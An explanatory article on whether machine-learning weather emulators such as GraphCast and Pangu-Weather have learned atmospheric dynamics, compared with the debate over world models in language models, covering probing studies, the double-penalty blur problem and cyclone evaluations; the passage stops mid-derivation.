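# Weather emulators and the debate over whether language models have world models

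## What are weather emulators and language models, and what is disputed about each?

A weather emulator is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state. It learns from decades of past weather, without solving the equations of motion. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a stretch of text continues, having learned from a very large body of writing. Both predict well, and researchers disagree about why. Meteorologists dispute whether an emulator has learned how the atmosphere works or only the patterns this produces in weather records. Researchers who study language models usually frame the same question as whether the network contains a "world model", roughly an internal representation of a system's state and of how that state changes, though writers use the term in several senses.

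Meteorologists can compare a weather emulator's behavior with the laws that govern the atmosphere, most of which physicists wrote down long before anyone trained a network on weather. Researchers who study language models lack this advantage, because no comparable set of equations exists for everything that people write about.

### How a physics-based forecast works

For decades weather services have relied on numerical weather prediction, in which a physics-based model solves the equations of the atmosphere on a computer. Pu and Kalnay (2018) describe the task as an initial value problem: given the atmosphere as it is now, work out what it will be later. The equations express the conservation of momentum, mass, energy and water vapour. Let $x(t)$ stand for the state at time $t$, meaning every temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a three-dimensional grid, and let $F$ stand for the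 rate of change that the equations assign to that state. In the simplest possible scheme the program computes

$$x(t+\Delta t) \approx x(t) + \Delta t \, F(x(t))$$

and then does the same again from the new state, until it reaches the hour of the forecast. Real schemes are more elaborate, but they share this loop.

The basic conservation laws determine only part of $F$. The high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a grid spacing of about 9 km, which is too coarse to resolve clouds and turbulence. ECMWF therefore represents these processes through assumptions about their effect on temperature, moisture and wind.

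Forecasters also have to estimate the starting state, because instruments leave much of the atmosphere unmeasured. They do this by data assimilation. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes how the centre combines readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and buoys with a short forecast from a slightly earlier time. The result is a best estimate of the current state, which meteorologists call an analysis. Where there are no readings, the analysis depends mostly on the short forecast.

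A reanalysis applies the same procedure to the past. ECMWF runs one modern forecasting model and one assimilation system over the whole period, so that software upgrades do not show up as changes in the weather (ECMWF, 2020). The result is a complete gridded history. Most emulators train on ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis. Because a physics-based model filled the gaps between observations, some physics reaches the emulators through their training data.

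### GraphCast, step by step

One learned alternative is GraphCast, an emulator from Google DeepMind (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). It takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state is a grid of 721 by 1,440 points covering the globe, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers: five surface quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and six atmospheric quantities, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 heights. A full state contains about 235 million numbers.

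The network processes its input in three stages. An encoder maps the grid points onto about 41,000 nodes of a coarser mesh that covers the globe. A processor passes information between the nodes through 16 layers, along links of very different lengths, so that information can reach nearby or distant nodes in a few steps. Finally, a decoder converts the result into changes in the values on the original grid, which are added to the latest state. None of these stages uses an equation of motion. The network instead computes its output using 36.7 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and then fixed.

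Lam and colleagues trained those parameters on 39 years of ERA5 data, from 1979 to 2017. They had the network make a prediction, measured the squared difference between the prediction and the ERA5 data, and adjusted every parameter slightly in the direction that reduced the difference. At first they measured the error over a single six-hour step. Later they fed the network's predictions back in as input and measured the error over as many as 12 steps, or three days. The training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips.

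GraphCast forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as inputs, a process called a rollout. Its first prediction becomes an input to the second, and the first and second predictions become the inputs to the third. From the third step on, it uses no observed states. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, which one chip completes in under a minute, while ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, needs around an hour on a supercomputer. The weakness of a rollout is that errors in one step carry into the next.

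Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from after GraphCast's training period. HRES was then the most accurate operational system that issues a single forecast instead of a range of possible ones. They scored both on 69 quantities at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of the targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. HRES was more accurate mostly in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training had given errors the least weight. When the researchers excluded the highest atmospheric level, GraphCast was significantly more accurate on 96.9% of the remaining targets.

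One objection to this result is that squared error favours blurred forecasts, because a forecast that spreads out an uncertain storm is penalised less than one that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place. GraphCast's forecasts grow smoother with lead time, while HRES's equations don't produce this blurring. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that minimised its error and compared them again. GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets, so smoothing accounts for little of its lead. The comparison did not test whether a smoothed atmosphere is physically possible.

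The journal *Science* published these results in 2023, and newer emulators have followed. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a November post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) names Google's WeatherNext 3 and ECMWF's AIFS as the highest-profile emulators. Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. The model takes in raw satellite images every hour alongside the usual analyses. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), live evaluations by the independent company Brightband ranked it the most accurate global model to date. The current AIFS entered service in May 2026 and, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, still takes its starting state from the physics-based system.

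### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the network predicts each token in real text from those before it, and the penalty is larger the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. To write text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is a rollout, like the one a weather emulator uses to make a forecast.

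The likeness is exact enough to write down. A language model treats the probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as a product of one-step predictions:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, write a weather forecast in the same form. If $W_i$ is the weather during the $i$-th six-hour window, and $W_0$ and $W_{-1}$ are the two windows before the forecast begins, then

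$$p(W_1, \dots, W_n \mid W_0, W_{-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(W_i \mid W_{i-1}, W_{i-2})$$

and a 15-day forecast is a product of 60 such factors. The main difference between the formulas is how far back each step reaches. The emulator uses two windows. A language model uses all the preceding text that fits into its input, which is far more than the five words or fewer that older statistical models of language usually took into account.

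GraphCast fits the pattern a little less well than its successor because it produces a single best guess at each step, without probabilities. WeatherNext 3 adds random noise inside its network to generate 64 different forecasts from one starting point, much as a language model can continue one opening in many ways. Pangu-Weather, an emulator from the Chinese company Huawei, even uses a variant of the transformer, the network design behind language models such as GPT-3.

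Weather emulators and language models are both trained only to predict what comes next. A network might do this by learning a rule that updates the state as the real system's laws do, or by learning many regularities that hold in the training data and happen to give the same answers there. Low error on familiar cases is consistent with either explanation.

### The two disputes

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) asked whether the emulator Pangu-Weather has encoded the dynamics of the atmosphere or only a form of pattern matching that keeps the forecast error small. In a real atmosphere, physics limits how fast a local disturbance spreads, but nothing in the network's training forbids a disturbance over the Pacific from altering the weather over Europe in a single step. They expected to see this kind of instant global response, but found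 that disturbances spread and developed largely in line with theory and observation, and concluded that the model "encodes realistic physics". Their evidence is qualitative, and they did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model for comparison.

Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, studied the same network at ECMWF and reached a much less favorable conclusion. Bonavita writes that Pangu-Weather is "not a general-purpose atmosphere simulator", because its forecast winds and pressures drift out of the balance that physical laws require. Bonavita regards emulators of this generation as tools for finding "predictable regressions", or statistical fits between the present state and a later one, and notes that they depend on a physics-based system for both their training data and their starting state. Both findings can be true,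 because a network could pass disturbances along realistically and still get the strength of the winds wrong. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how faithful a network must be before its behavior counts as "physics". The disagreement has continued after the models that started it were superseded. In November 2026, Gavin wrote that emulators learn correlations rather than learning physics and then applying it.

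In the debate over language models, the sceptics made their case first. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world". They reasoned that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine. High scores on tests of understanding did not persuade them. Earlier researchers had altered such tests to remove accidental cues in the wording, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues took the results as proof that the models had been relying on those cues.

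Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network memorises "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, or relies on an internal representation of the process that produces the sequences it is trained on. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board, and reported evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board position and used it to predict legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven language models and reported stronger support. If the result holds, it refutes the general claim that training on bare sequences can never give a model a representation of what produced them. It is weaker evidence against the claim about meaning in human language, because a list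 of Othello moves completely determines the board position, while a text seldom determines the situation it describes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues were also concerned with a speaker's intentions, which have no counterpart in Othello.

Researchers in both fields have looked for evidence that could show whether a model has learned a rule or only stored a collection of regularities. Scores are the most common kind of evidence, and meteorologists also check whether the parts of a forecast agree with one another. Out-of-distribution tests use cases unlike those in the training data, where a stored regularity should fail sooner than a rule. In an intervention, the experimenter deliberately changes something, such as the heat supplied to the tropical air or the position of a piece on a board, and compares the model's response with the one that theory predicts. Other researchers read quantities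 out of the network's internal activity and alter them to see whether the predictions change. Researchers also use long rollouts, in which a model runs for weeks or years on its own output, because small faults in a learned rule then have time to build up.

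## What do "world model" and "learned dynamics" mean?

"World model" has no agreed definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds that people apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Meteorologists usually ask instead whether an emulator has learned the dynamics of the atmosphere. However, ECMWF has used the term for GraphDOP, a network it trained directly on observations. The definition matters in both fields because the same network can meet one and fail another.

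### Definitions in use

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward, a world model is a learned simulator. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used the term this way in 2018. The simulator predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action, and a planner can run it repeatedly to test courses of action before choosing one. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines this formally using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state. Every language model meets this definition. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and $T$ appends the token to the text. The match is exact but uninformative, because appending a token takes no knowledge of the world. Any such knowledge would lie in how the model chooses the token. A weather emulator also meets the definition, as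 a simulator without actions. Sceptics in either field could therefore accept that a model is a world model in this sense without changing their position.

The Othello researchers used "world model" to mean a simple mapping from the network's internal activity to the position on the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) generalizes this definition. A world $W$ produces data $X$, which the network turns into internal activity $Z$ and then into an output $Y$. The activity contains a world model if a simple function, usually linear, recovers a simplified description $M$ of the world from $Z$. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns camera images into motor commands, and $M$ is the robot's position on a floor plan.

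Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if an equally simple function cannot recover $M$ from the raw data, and as "emergent" only if $M$ is not already present in the output. It is "causal" if $M$ predicts some aspect of what the network does next. The "learned" condition is hard to meet in weather. A probe that reads temperature from GraphCast's internal activity would be weak evidence of a learned world model, since GraphCast receives temperature as input. Even an input with far fewer variables can contain information about the whole state. For a system described by $n$ numbers, a theorem of Floris Takens shows that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity generally contain a distorted copy of all $n$. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition also does not cover how states change, which they leave for later work.

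Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, define a world model by a set of states and a state map $\phi$, which assigns a state to every possible input. They judge a network by its behavior rather than its internal activity. The network should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state, and usually differently if they don't. For example, if two lists of directions end at the same street corner, the network should allow the same onward routes after both.

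The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell requires more of a world model in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Mitchell describes the mental models behind human understanding as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture cause and effect. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table covers only the questions whose answers are stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a gravity simulator. Mitchell places the geometry of word meanings in language models near the map, and their ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story near the orrery. When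 she wrote the piece, she knew of little evidence that they had anything like the simulator. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that even tracking states and their transitions falls short of human-level understanding.

Meteorologists start from the equations that govern the atmosphere. Erfani (2026), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, describes most emulators as learned evolution operators, functions that take the state at one time and return the state a fixed interval later. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents an emulator of that name, likewise describes the network as an approximation to an unknown true operator. In mathematics, the flow of a set of equations is the rule that carries every state forward in time. An emulator has learned the dynamics if it reproduces this flow, including for states that nobody has recorded.

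Erfani points out that this setup is a choice inherited from physics-based forecasting. One could instead treat weather maps as frames of a video and train a network to turn one sequence of frames into another. Emulators also follow the physics-based approach only in part. The conventional equations give rates of change for wind, temperature and moisture, and determine vertical motion and the heights of pressure surfaces from the other variables at the same moment. Emulators typically advance all of these variables together, and nothing in their design enforces the relations between them.

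### The state-map condition

These ideas can be put in one notation. Suppose the world has a state $s_t$ that changes according to a law

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$$

where $F$ carries the state across a whole step, such as six hours of weather. Let $x$ be an input to the network, $G$ one step of the network's prediction, and $\phi$ the map from inputs to states. The network has learned the law if

$$\phi(G(x)) = F(\phi(x)).$$

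On the left side of the equation, the network makes its prediction and someone reads the state from the result. On the right side, someone reads the state first and then applies the true law. The two answers should agree, at least approximately, for every input the claim covers. The range of inputs matters as much as the equation, because a table of stored cases satisfies the equation perfectly on those cases.

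For an emulator, the input is already a gridded state, so $\phi$ is nearly trivial and the condition requires $G$ to match $F$. The match can't be perfect, because the grid leaves out small clouds and turbulence, so a gridded state does not completely determine the next one. GraphCast also takes in two states, while the formula has one. But a physics-based model gives meteorologists a good approximation to the right-hand side, which they can compare with the emulator's output.

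With text the condition needs more care. Suppose that $x$ is a list of turns taken by a taxi, so that $\phi(x)$ is the intersection the taxi has reached. The law now depends on the next turn $a_t$ as well:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

If the network adds "north" to the list, working out the new location from the longer list gives the same answer as driving one block north from the old location. This is a fact about streets that holds for any legal turn, whichever network chose it, so it isn't evidence about the network.

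Researchers therefore have to apply the condition inside the network. Let $z(x)$ be its internal activity after it has processed the text $x$, and let $g$ be a probe. The network encodes the state if

$$g(z(x)) = \phi(x).$$

Even so, the network might work out each location afresh from the full list of turns instead of updating the old state, because a language model has access to all the earlier text at every step. To find out, an experimenter can alter the network's internal activity until the probe reads a different intersection, then check whether the network's next turns fit the streets there.

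An emulator is given the state, and the question is whether it has learned the law. By contrast, a network trained on lists of turns or moves has to work out the state, and once it has the state, the law is often simple. For ordinary writing, researchers have neither an agreed list of states nor a formula for $F$.

Having a known $F$ does not make the law easy to verify, because nobody can compare $G$ with $F$ on every possible state. Researchers check particular physical relations instead, such as the conservation of mass. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, work out how much such checks can establish. If $J$ is the set of relations that someone can test, and $Q_j[\tilde F]$ measures how badly a candidate law $\tilde F$ violates relation $j$, then the laws that pass every test form the set

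$$\mathfrak{F}_J = \{\tilde F : Q_j[\tilde F] = 0 \text{ for all } j \in J\}.$$

Each further test can rule out more laws, but some of those left may still be far from the true one. Lassen and colleagues therefore distinguish a forecast's accuracy and physical consistency from its "dynamical fidelity", their term for following the correct evolution.

They measured one part of this fidelity in the stratosphere. They took 772 winter starting times since 1979 at which the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the large-scale circulation around the Arctic, was close to neutral. In ERA5 they found 672 combinations of earlier conditions that reliably predicted how the index would develop, and they checked whether three emulators reproduced these developments from the same starting times. FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every lead time, but over days six to ten Pangu-Weather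 reproduced the ERA5 relationships most closely, with an average error in the index of 0.09, against 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast. The reason for these errors in the index is less clear, because some of the combinations summarise up to 30 days of earlier weather, far more than the emulators receive, so an emulator could miss a development either because the law it learned is wrong or because it lacked the information.

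### Five claims that need different evidence

When someone says that a network "has a world model" or "has learned the physics", they may be making any of five claims.

- The model predicts well. Scores on unseen data settle this, but high scores are compatible with knowing nothing about the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.
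- The model encodes the state. The usual evidence is a probe, together with a check that the raw input does not give up the same information as easily. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that a probe shows only that information is present. With the right apparatus one could recover a word from the ripples made by throwing its letters into a pond, and the pond would still not represent the word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly holds that a match between a network's structure and the world's is not enough unless the match plays an appropriate role in how the network works.
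- The model encodes the law of change. This requires showing that it carries states forward as $F$ does, including states unlike those in its training data, or that an altered internal state leads to the right successor.
- The model responds correctly to interventions. A network could reproduce undisturbed weather very well and still fail when an experimenter heats the tropics, because nothing in its training showed what an outside disturbance does.
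- The model reuses the state on new tasks. Kepler's ellipses predicted where planets would be, while Newton's laws also applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits. To look for this kind of reuse, Vafa, Chang and colleagues give a trained network small new datasets in which the answers depend only on the state, and examine how it generalises.

Much of the disagreement over Pangu-Weather comes from treating different claims as one. Hakim and Masanam found that the model responded realistically to changes they made, including a steady source of heat in the tropics. This is evidence about how it handles interventions. Bonavita found an imbalance between the model's winds and pressures, which is evidence against it having learned an accurate law of change. These results appear to contradict each other only if the first is taken to mean that the model has learned physics and the second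 that it has not.

Both sides of the language debate can cite the networks that Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on how the researchers had generated the training routes. By the tests used in the Othello work, these networks encode the state. The researchers then checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A true street map would score 1 on this test, and the networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50.

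Because of this failure, a network trained on shortest paths handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. It is accurate to say both that this network tracks the taxi's location and that it has no coherent map. A network trained on random walks through the city still completed 97% of its routes when half of the turns were replaced. What a network learns about the streets therefore depends heavily on the journeys it was trained on, and a result for one network may not hold for others.

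Vafa, Chen and colleagues also prove that a network has recovered the whole system of states and transitions if it is exactly right about which tokens may come next after every possible sequence. Next-token prediction can therefore yield a world model in principle. But real networks fall short of perfection, and the disc game shows that a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee a nearly perfect world model.

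### Could emulators be solving different equations?

The state-map condition constrains a network's results but not how it computes them. In classical mechanics, for example, Newton's force law and the principle of least action look quite different but give the same orbits. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) ask whether emulators might be solving physical equations other than the conventional ones. They note that emulators of different designs have similar forecast skill and represent the atmosphere in similar ways, which suggests a shared description. They then argue that the networks' design and training limit the form such a description could take.

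In slides by Craig and colleagues for a talk of the same title, the argument begins with the structure of the networks. At each of its $N$ mesh points, an emulator holds a long list of numbers $X_n$, known as latent variables. Each layer computes a correction $v_i$ from the lists and adds it:

$$X_n^{(i+1)} = X_n^{(i)} + v_i\big(X_n^{(i)};\, X_1^{(i)}, \dots, X_N^{(i)}\big)$$

This has the same form as the time-stepping loop of a physics-based model. If the network had very many layers, each making a very small change, the sum would approach a differential equation in a variable $s$, the depth in the network. Depth is separate from time in the atmosphere, which GraphCast advances by six hours each time it goes through all 16 layers.

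The next step is to treat each list as the position of a particle, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. GraphCast would then have about 41,000 particles, one for each mesh point. These particles, which aren't parcels of air, move through the abstract space as the layers change their numbers, while the mesh points stay fixed on the globe. All the particles follow the same rule, and distant ones can affect each other. Craig and colleagues compare this to a plasma whose particles do not collide.

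The hypothesis proper is that this motion is a gradient flow. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) defines a gradient flow as motion along the path of steepest descent (or ascent) of an energy. Craig and colleagues propose that the particles descend towards the minimum of a "free energy" that the network has learned during training. If $\alpha$ describes how the particles are distributed, the proposed energy has the form

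$$\mathcal{F}[\alpha] = \iint W(X,X')\,d\alpha\,d\alpha' + \int V(X)\,d\alpha + \int \alpha \log \alpha \, dX.$$

The first term gives the energy of each pair of particles, and the second gives the energy of each particle's own position. The third is lower when the particles are more spread out. On this account, each forecast step starts with new input that puts the particles out of equilibrium. The layers then move the particles to lower the total of the three terms, and the positions where they settle encode the weather six hours later.

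Some of these steps are better supported than others. The layers add corrections by design. Treating depth as continuous is an approximation, and mathematicians have justified the resulting particle equations rigorously only for certain toy models. The particle picture would describe any network of this design, so it is not evidence about the atmosphere. The gradient flow is a conjecture. Craig and colleagues argue that training favors a direct path from the initial to the final state, but they mark that step "not rigorous". They have not derived $W$ or $V$, and they list what the latent variables mean and how the free energy depends on them as open questions.

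Craig and colleagues' evidence is the order in which a network makes its changes. A system moving down a gradient slows as it nears the minimum, so the largest corrections should come first. The slides add a further hypothesis, that the largest corrections are also the broadest. If so, early layers should alter weather patterns across whole continents and later layers should fill in detail. Craig and colleagues found this progression in GraphCast and in Microsoft's emulator Aurora.

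In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), from the same group, found the same progression from large to small scales by a more direct method. They trained a simple translator for each layer so that the network's own decoder could turn the unfinished internal activity into a weather map. They then subtracted each map from the next to see what each layer had added. For GraphCast's pressure pattern about five kilometres up, the average wavenumber of the change rose from 13 to 71, which means the typical size of the features being changed fell from roughly 1,500 km to under 300 km. The average wavenumber rose from 27 to 107 in Aurora and from 12 to 25 in ArchesWeather, a smaller emulator. The progression was smooth in GraphCast, but Aurora jumped back to larger scales when its processing moved to its coarsest grid.

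Beylich and colleagues themselves give a simpler explanation. Most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so a network trained to reduce its overall error should correct large-scale errors first. We would expect this progression from large to small scales with or without a free energy, so it gives little reason to prefer the gradient-flow hypothesis.

Another of their results complicates the particle account. When they skipped all of GraphCast's processor layers and passed the encoder's output straight to the decoder, the predicted change in the pressure pattern still correlated at 0.82 with the change in the full forecast. Much of the forecast is therefore in place before the particles move, and a theory of their motion would not explain that part.

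The evidence for the hypothesis would be much stronger if someone could write down a free energy and show that it falls from layer to layer on new cases. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) offer another description in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. They infer from GraphCast's speed and accuracy that it must use some "reduced-order model", a version of the dynamics with fewer variables than the full equations. If either idea is right, an emulator could have learned the dynamics even if a researcher found none of the terms of the conventional equations in it. Finding a gradient flow would not prove that the emulator had learned the dynamics either, because a network can settle smoothly into the wrong forecast.

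## Can a model predict well and still be inconsistent?

A forecast can have a small average error and still describe an atmosphere that could not exist, though a network that beats ECMWF's physics-based model on most scores seems likely to have learned something about how the atmosphere works. Similarly, nearly every turn produced by the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes is legal, but their routes together imply a street map that no city could have. Whether such inconsistency counts against learned dynamics or a world model depends on its cause.

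### Why a blurred forecast can win

Suppose that an area of low pressure, 20 hectopascals (hPa) deep, will lie over either town A or town B tomorrow, with equal probability. A sharp forecast puts the whole low at A. Half the time this is right, and half the time it is wrong by 20 hPa at both towns, for a summed squared error of $20^2 + 20^2 = 800$, so the expected error is 400. A blurred forecast puts a low of 10 hPa at each town. It is always wrong by 10 hPa at both towns, for an error of $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. The blurred forecast has half the expected error, although two shallow lows never occur.

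Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts once where it is missing and again where it should not be. For any forecast $x$ and uncertain outcome $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-Y\|^2 = \|x-\mathbb{E}[Y]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|Y-\mathbb{E}[Y]\|^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when $x$ is the average of all possible outcomes. When the starting state is uncertain, a network trained on squared error would therefore blur its forecasts even if it had learned the laws of the atmosphere perfectly, so blur alone does not show that a network failed to learn them.

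Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blur is best when a weather pattern is partly predictable. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the forecast and the real pattern, and $\sigma$ the strength of the forecast pattern relative to the real one. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast of realistic strength has an error of 1, the same as a forecast with no pattern at all. A forecast at half strength has an error of 0.75. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, so training weakens them most. In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, Subich and colleagues found that a quarter of the energy was missing at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, although the grid points are only 28 km apart.

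Pangu-Weather's developers trained it to minimize absolute error, which favors the median outcome over the mean. If the low in the example were equally likely to be at any of three towns, the best forecast by this measure would have no low anywhere.

### Bonavita's critique of Pangu-Weather

Bonavita first compared the energy spectra of Pangu-Weather's forecasts with those of ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based model. Energy spectra show how much of the variation in a field comes from features of each size. The physics-based model's spectra hardly changed during the forecast. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km, and most of the loss came in the first 24 hours. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* reports a similar shortfall for ten days in July 2021. The effect can be seen in a forecast for Typhoon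 Doksuri made five and a half days ahead. Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa and the physics-based model predicted 957 hPa, while the real storm reached 944 hPa.

Bonavita also tested whether the forecast winds fitted the forecast pressures. Outside the tropics, the force from pressure differences and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, and large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure. The wind that would balance the two exactly is the geostrophic wind:

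$$\mathbf{V}_g = \frac{1}{f}\,\hat{\mathbf{k}} \times \nabla_p \Phi$$

Here $f$ is the strength of the Coriolis effect at a given latitude, $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ points upward, and $\nabla_p\Phi$ is the slope of a surface of constant pressure, multiplied by gravity. The small difference between the actual and geostrophic winds makes air converge in some places and spread out in others. Where air converges near the ground, it has to rise, which produces cloud and rain.

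In Pangu-Weather this difference was too small relative to the geostrophic wind, so its winds were closer to perfect balance than real winds are. The difference shrank further as the forecast went on. Bonavita used the conservation of mass to calculate the rising and sinking motion that the forecast winds implied, and found it about 40% weaker than in a physics-based forecast of the same nominal resolution. These wind measurements cover only a few days in September 2023, so the percentage is less certain than the finding that the motion was weaker.

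Averaging would produce this kind of error. The geostrophic relation is linear, so the average of several balanced states is also balanced. The unbalanced part of the wind is less predictable and varies more between possible outcomes, so more of it cancels in the average. But averaging does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Pangu-Weather's forecasts did not match a true average. Bonavita compared them with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting states. In the first day, the ensemble mean kept nearly all of its small-scale energy, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its own.

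This early loss is a more serious fault in Pangu-Weather than blur in general. The physics-based forecasts still agreed about the small features at that stage, so the atmosphere's unpredictability can't explain why the network lost them. More likely, it hadn't learned how they develop. Subich and colleagues' measurements of a lower-resolution GraphCast during training support this explanation. The strength of its forecast features at a scale of about 400 km rose and fell with its ability to predict them, which suggests that the blur was partly due to what the network had not yet learned.

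The ensemble mean also shows that a forecast can have low squared error without being realistic. From day three to day ten, Pangu-Weather's errors were slightly smaller than those of the single physics-based forecast, but the ensemble mean did much better than either, though nobody regards it as a state the atmosphere could be in. Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather's advantage came at least partly from its reduced variability, but left open how much. That part appears to be small for GraphCast, which kept most of its lead when Lam and colleagues optimally blurred both systems' forecasts.

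### Weak but coherent cyclones

Tropical cyclones are a harder test, because wind, pressure and temperature all have to fit together within a few hundred kilometers. *Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet v2 on 50 cyclones from 2022, ten in each of five ocean basins, and compared their forecasts with observations and with three physics-based models. All four emulators predicted the storms' positions well, with an average error under 200 km after four days. But they consistently underestimated wind speeds. After three days, the error in maximum wind reached 15 to 18 m/s in some regions, compared with roughly 5 to 10 m/s for GFS, the American physics-based model.

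The features of these weak storms were nevertheless consistent with one another. Lower central pressure went with stronger wind, as it does in real cyclones. The emulators also reproduced the core of warm air that keeps a cyclone's pressure low. In the North Indian Ocean this core was 2–3°C warmer than its surroundings, compared with 3–4°C in ERA5 and more than 4°C in GFS. Air converged too weakly near the surface, as expected in a weaker storm. *Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu et al., 2026) credits the emulators with an "implicit comprehension" of cyclone dynamics.

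That conclusion goes further than the evidence. ERA5's own cyclones are too weak but physically coherent, so a network could reproduce their typical structure without a rule for how one quantity drives another. Many of the comparisons also average over all the storms in a basin, which can hide inconsistencies in single forecasts. The results do count against the idea that the network fits each quantity separately, because separate fits would probably not weaken together.

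Much of the weakness of emulated cyclones comes from the training data. *3DTCR* (2026) measured cyclone winds in 2,242 forecasts from the emulator FuXi and found them too low by 17.1 m/s on average. The corresponding winds in ERA5, FuXi's training data, were too low by 15.4 m/s. An emulator that learned ERA5's dynamics perfectly would still underestimate the winds in most cyclones, so a comparison with real storms can't by itself show that the emulator learned badly.

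### Removing the blur

Defenders of emulators can reply that physics-based models are not fully realistic either. Subich and colleagues point out that these models use artificial damping to keep the calculations stable and that they approximate processes smaller than the grid, so they also behave unrealistically at scales well above their grid spacing. In Sahu and colleagues' average North Indian cyclone, the central pressure was about 992 hPa in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and ECMWF's physics-based model. The British physics-based model produced a weaker storm, with a central pressure of 996 hPa.

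A stronger reply is that developers can remove the incentive to blur. Subich and colleagues did this by changing the formula for GraphCast's training error. They split each weather map into patterns of different sizes. For patterns of one size, let $P_x$ be the energy in the forecast, $P_y$ the energy in the real weather, and $C$ the correlation between the two. The squared error is then

$$\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_xP_y}\,(1-C).$$

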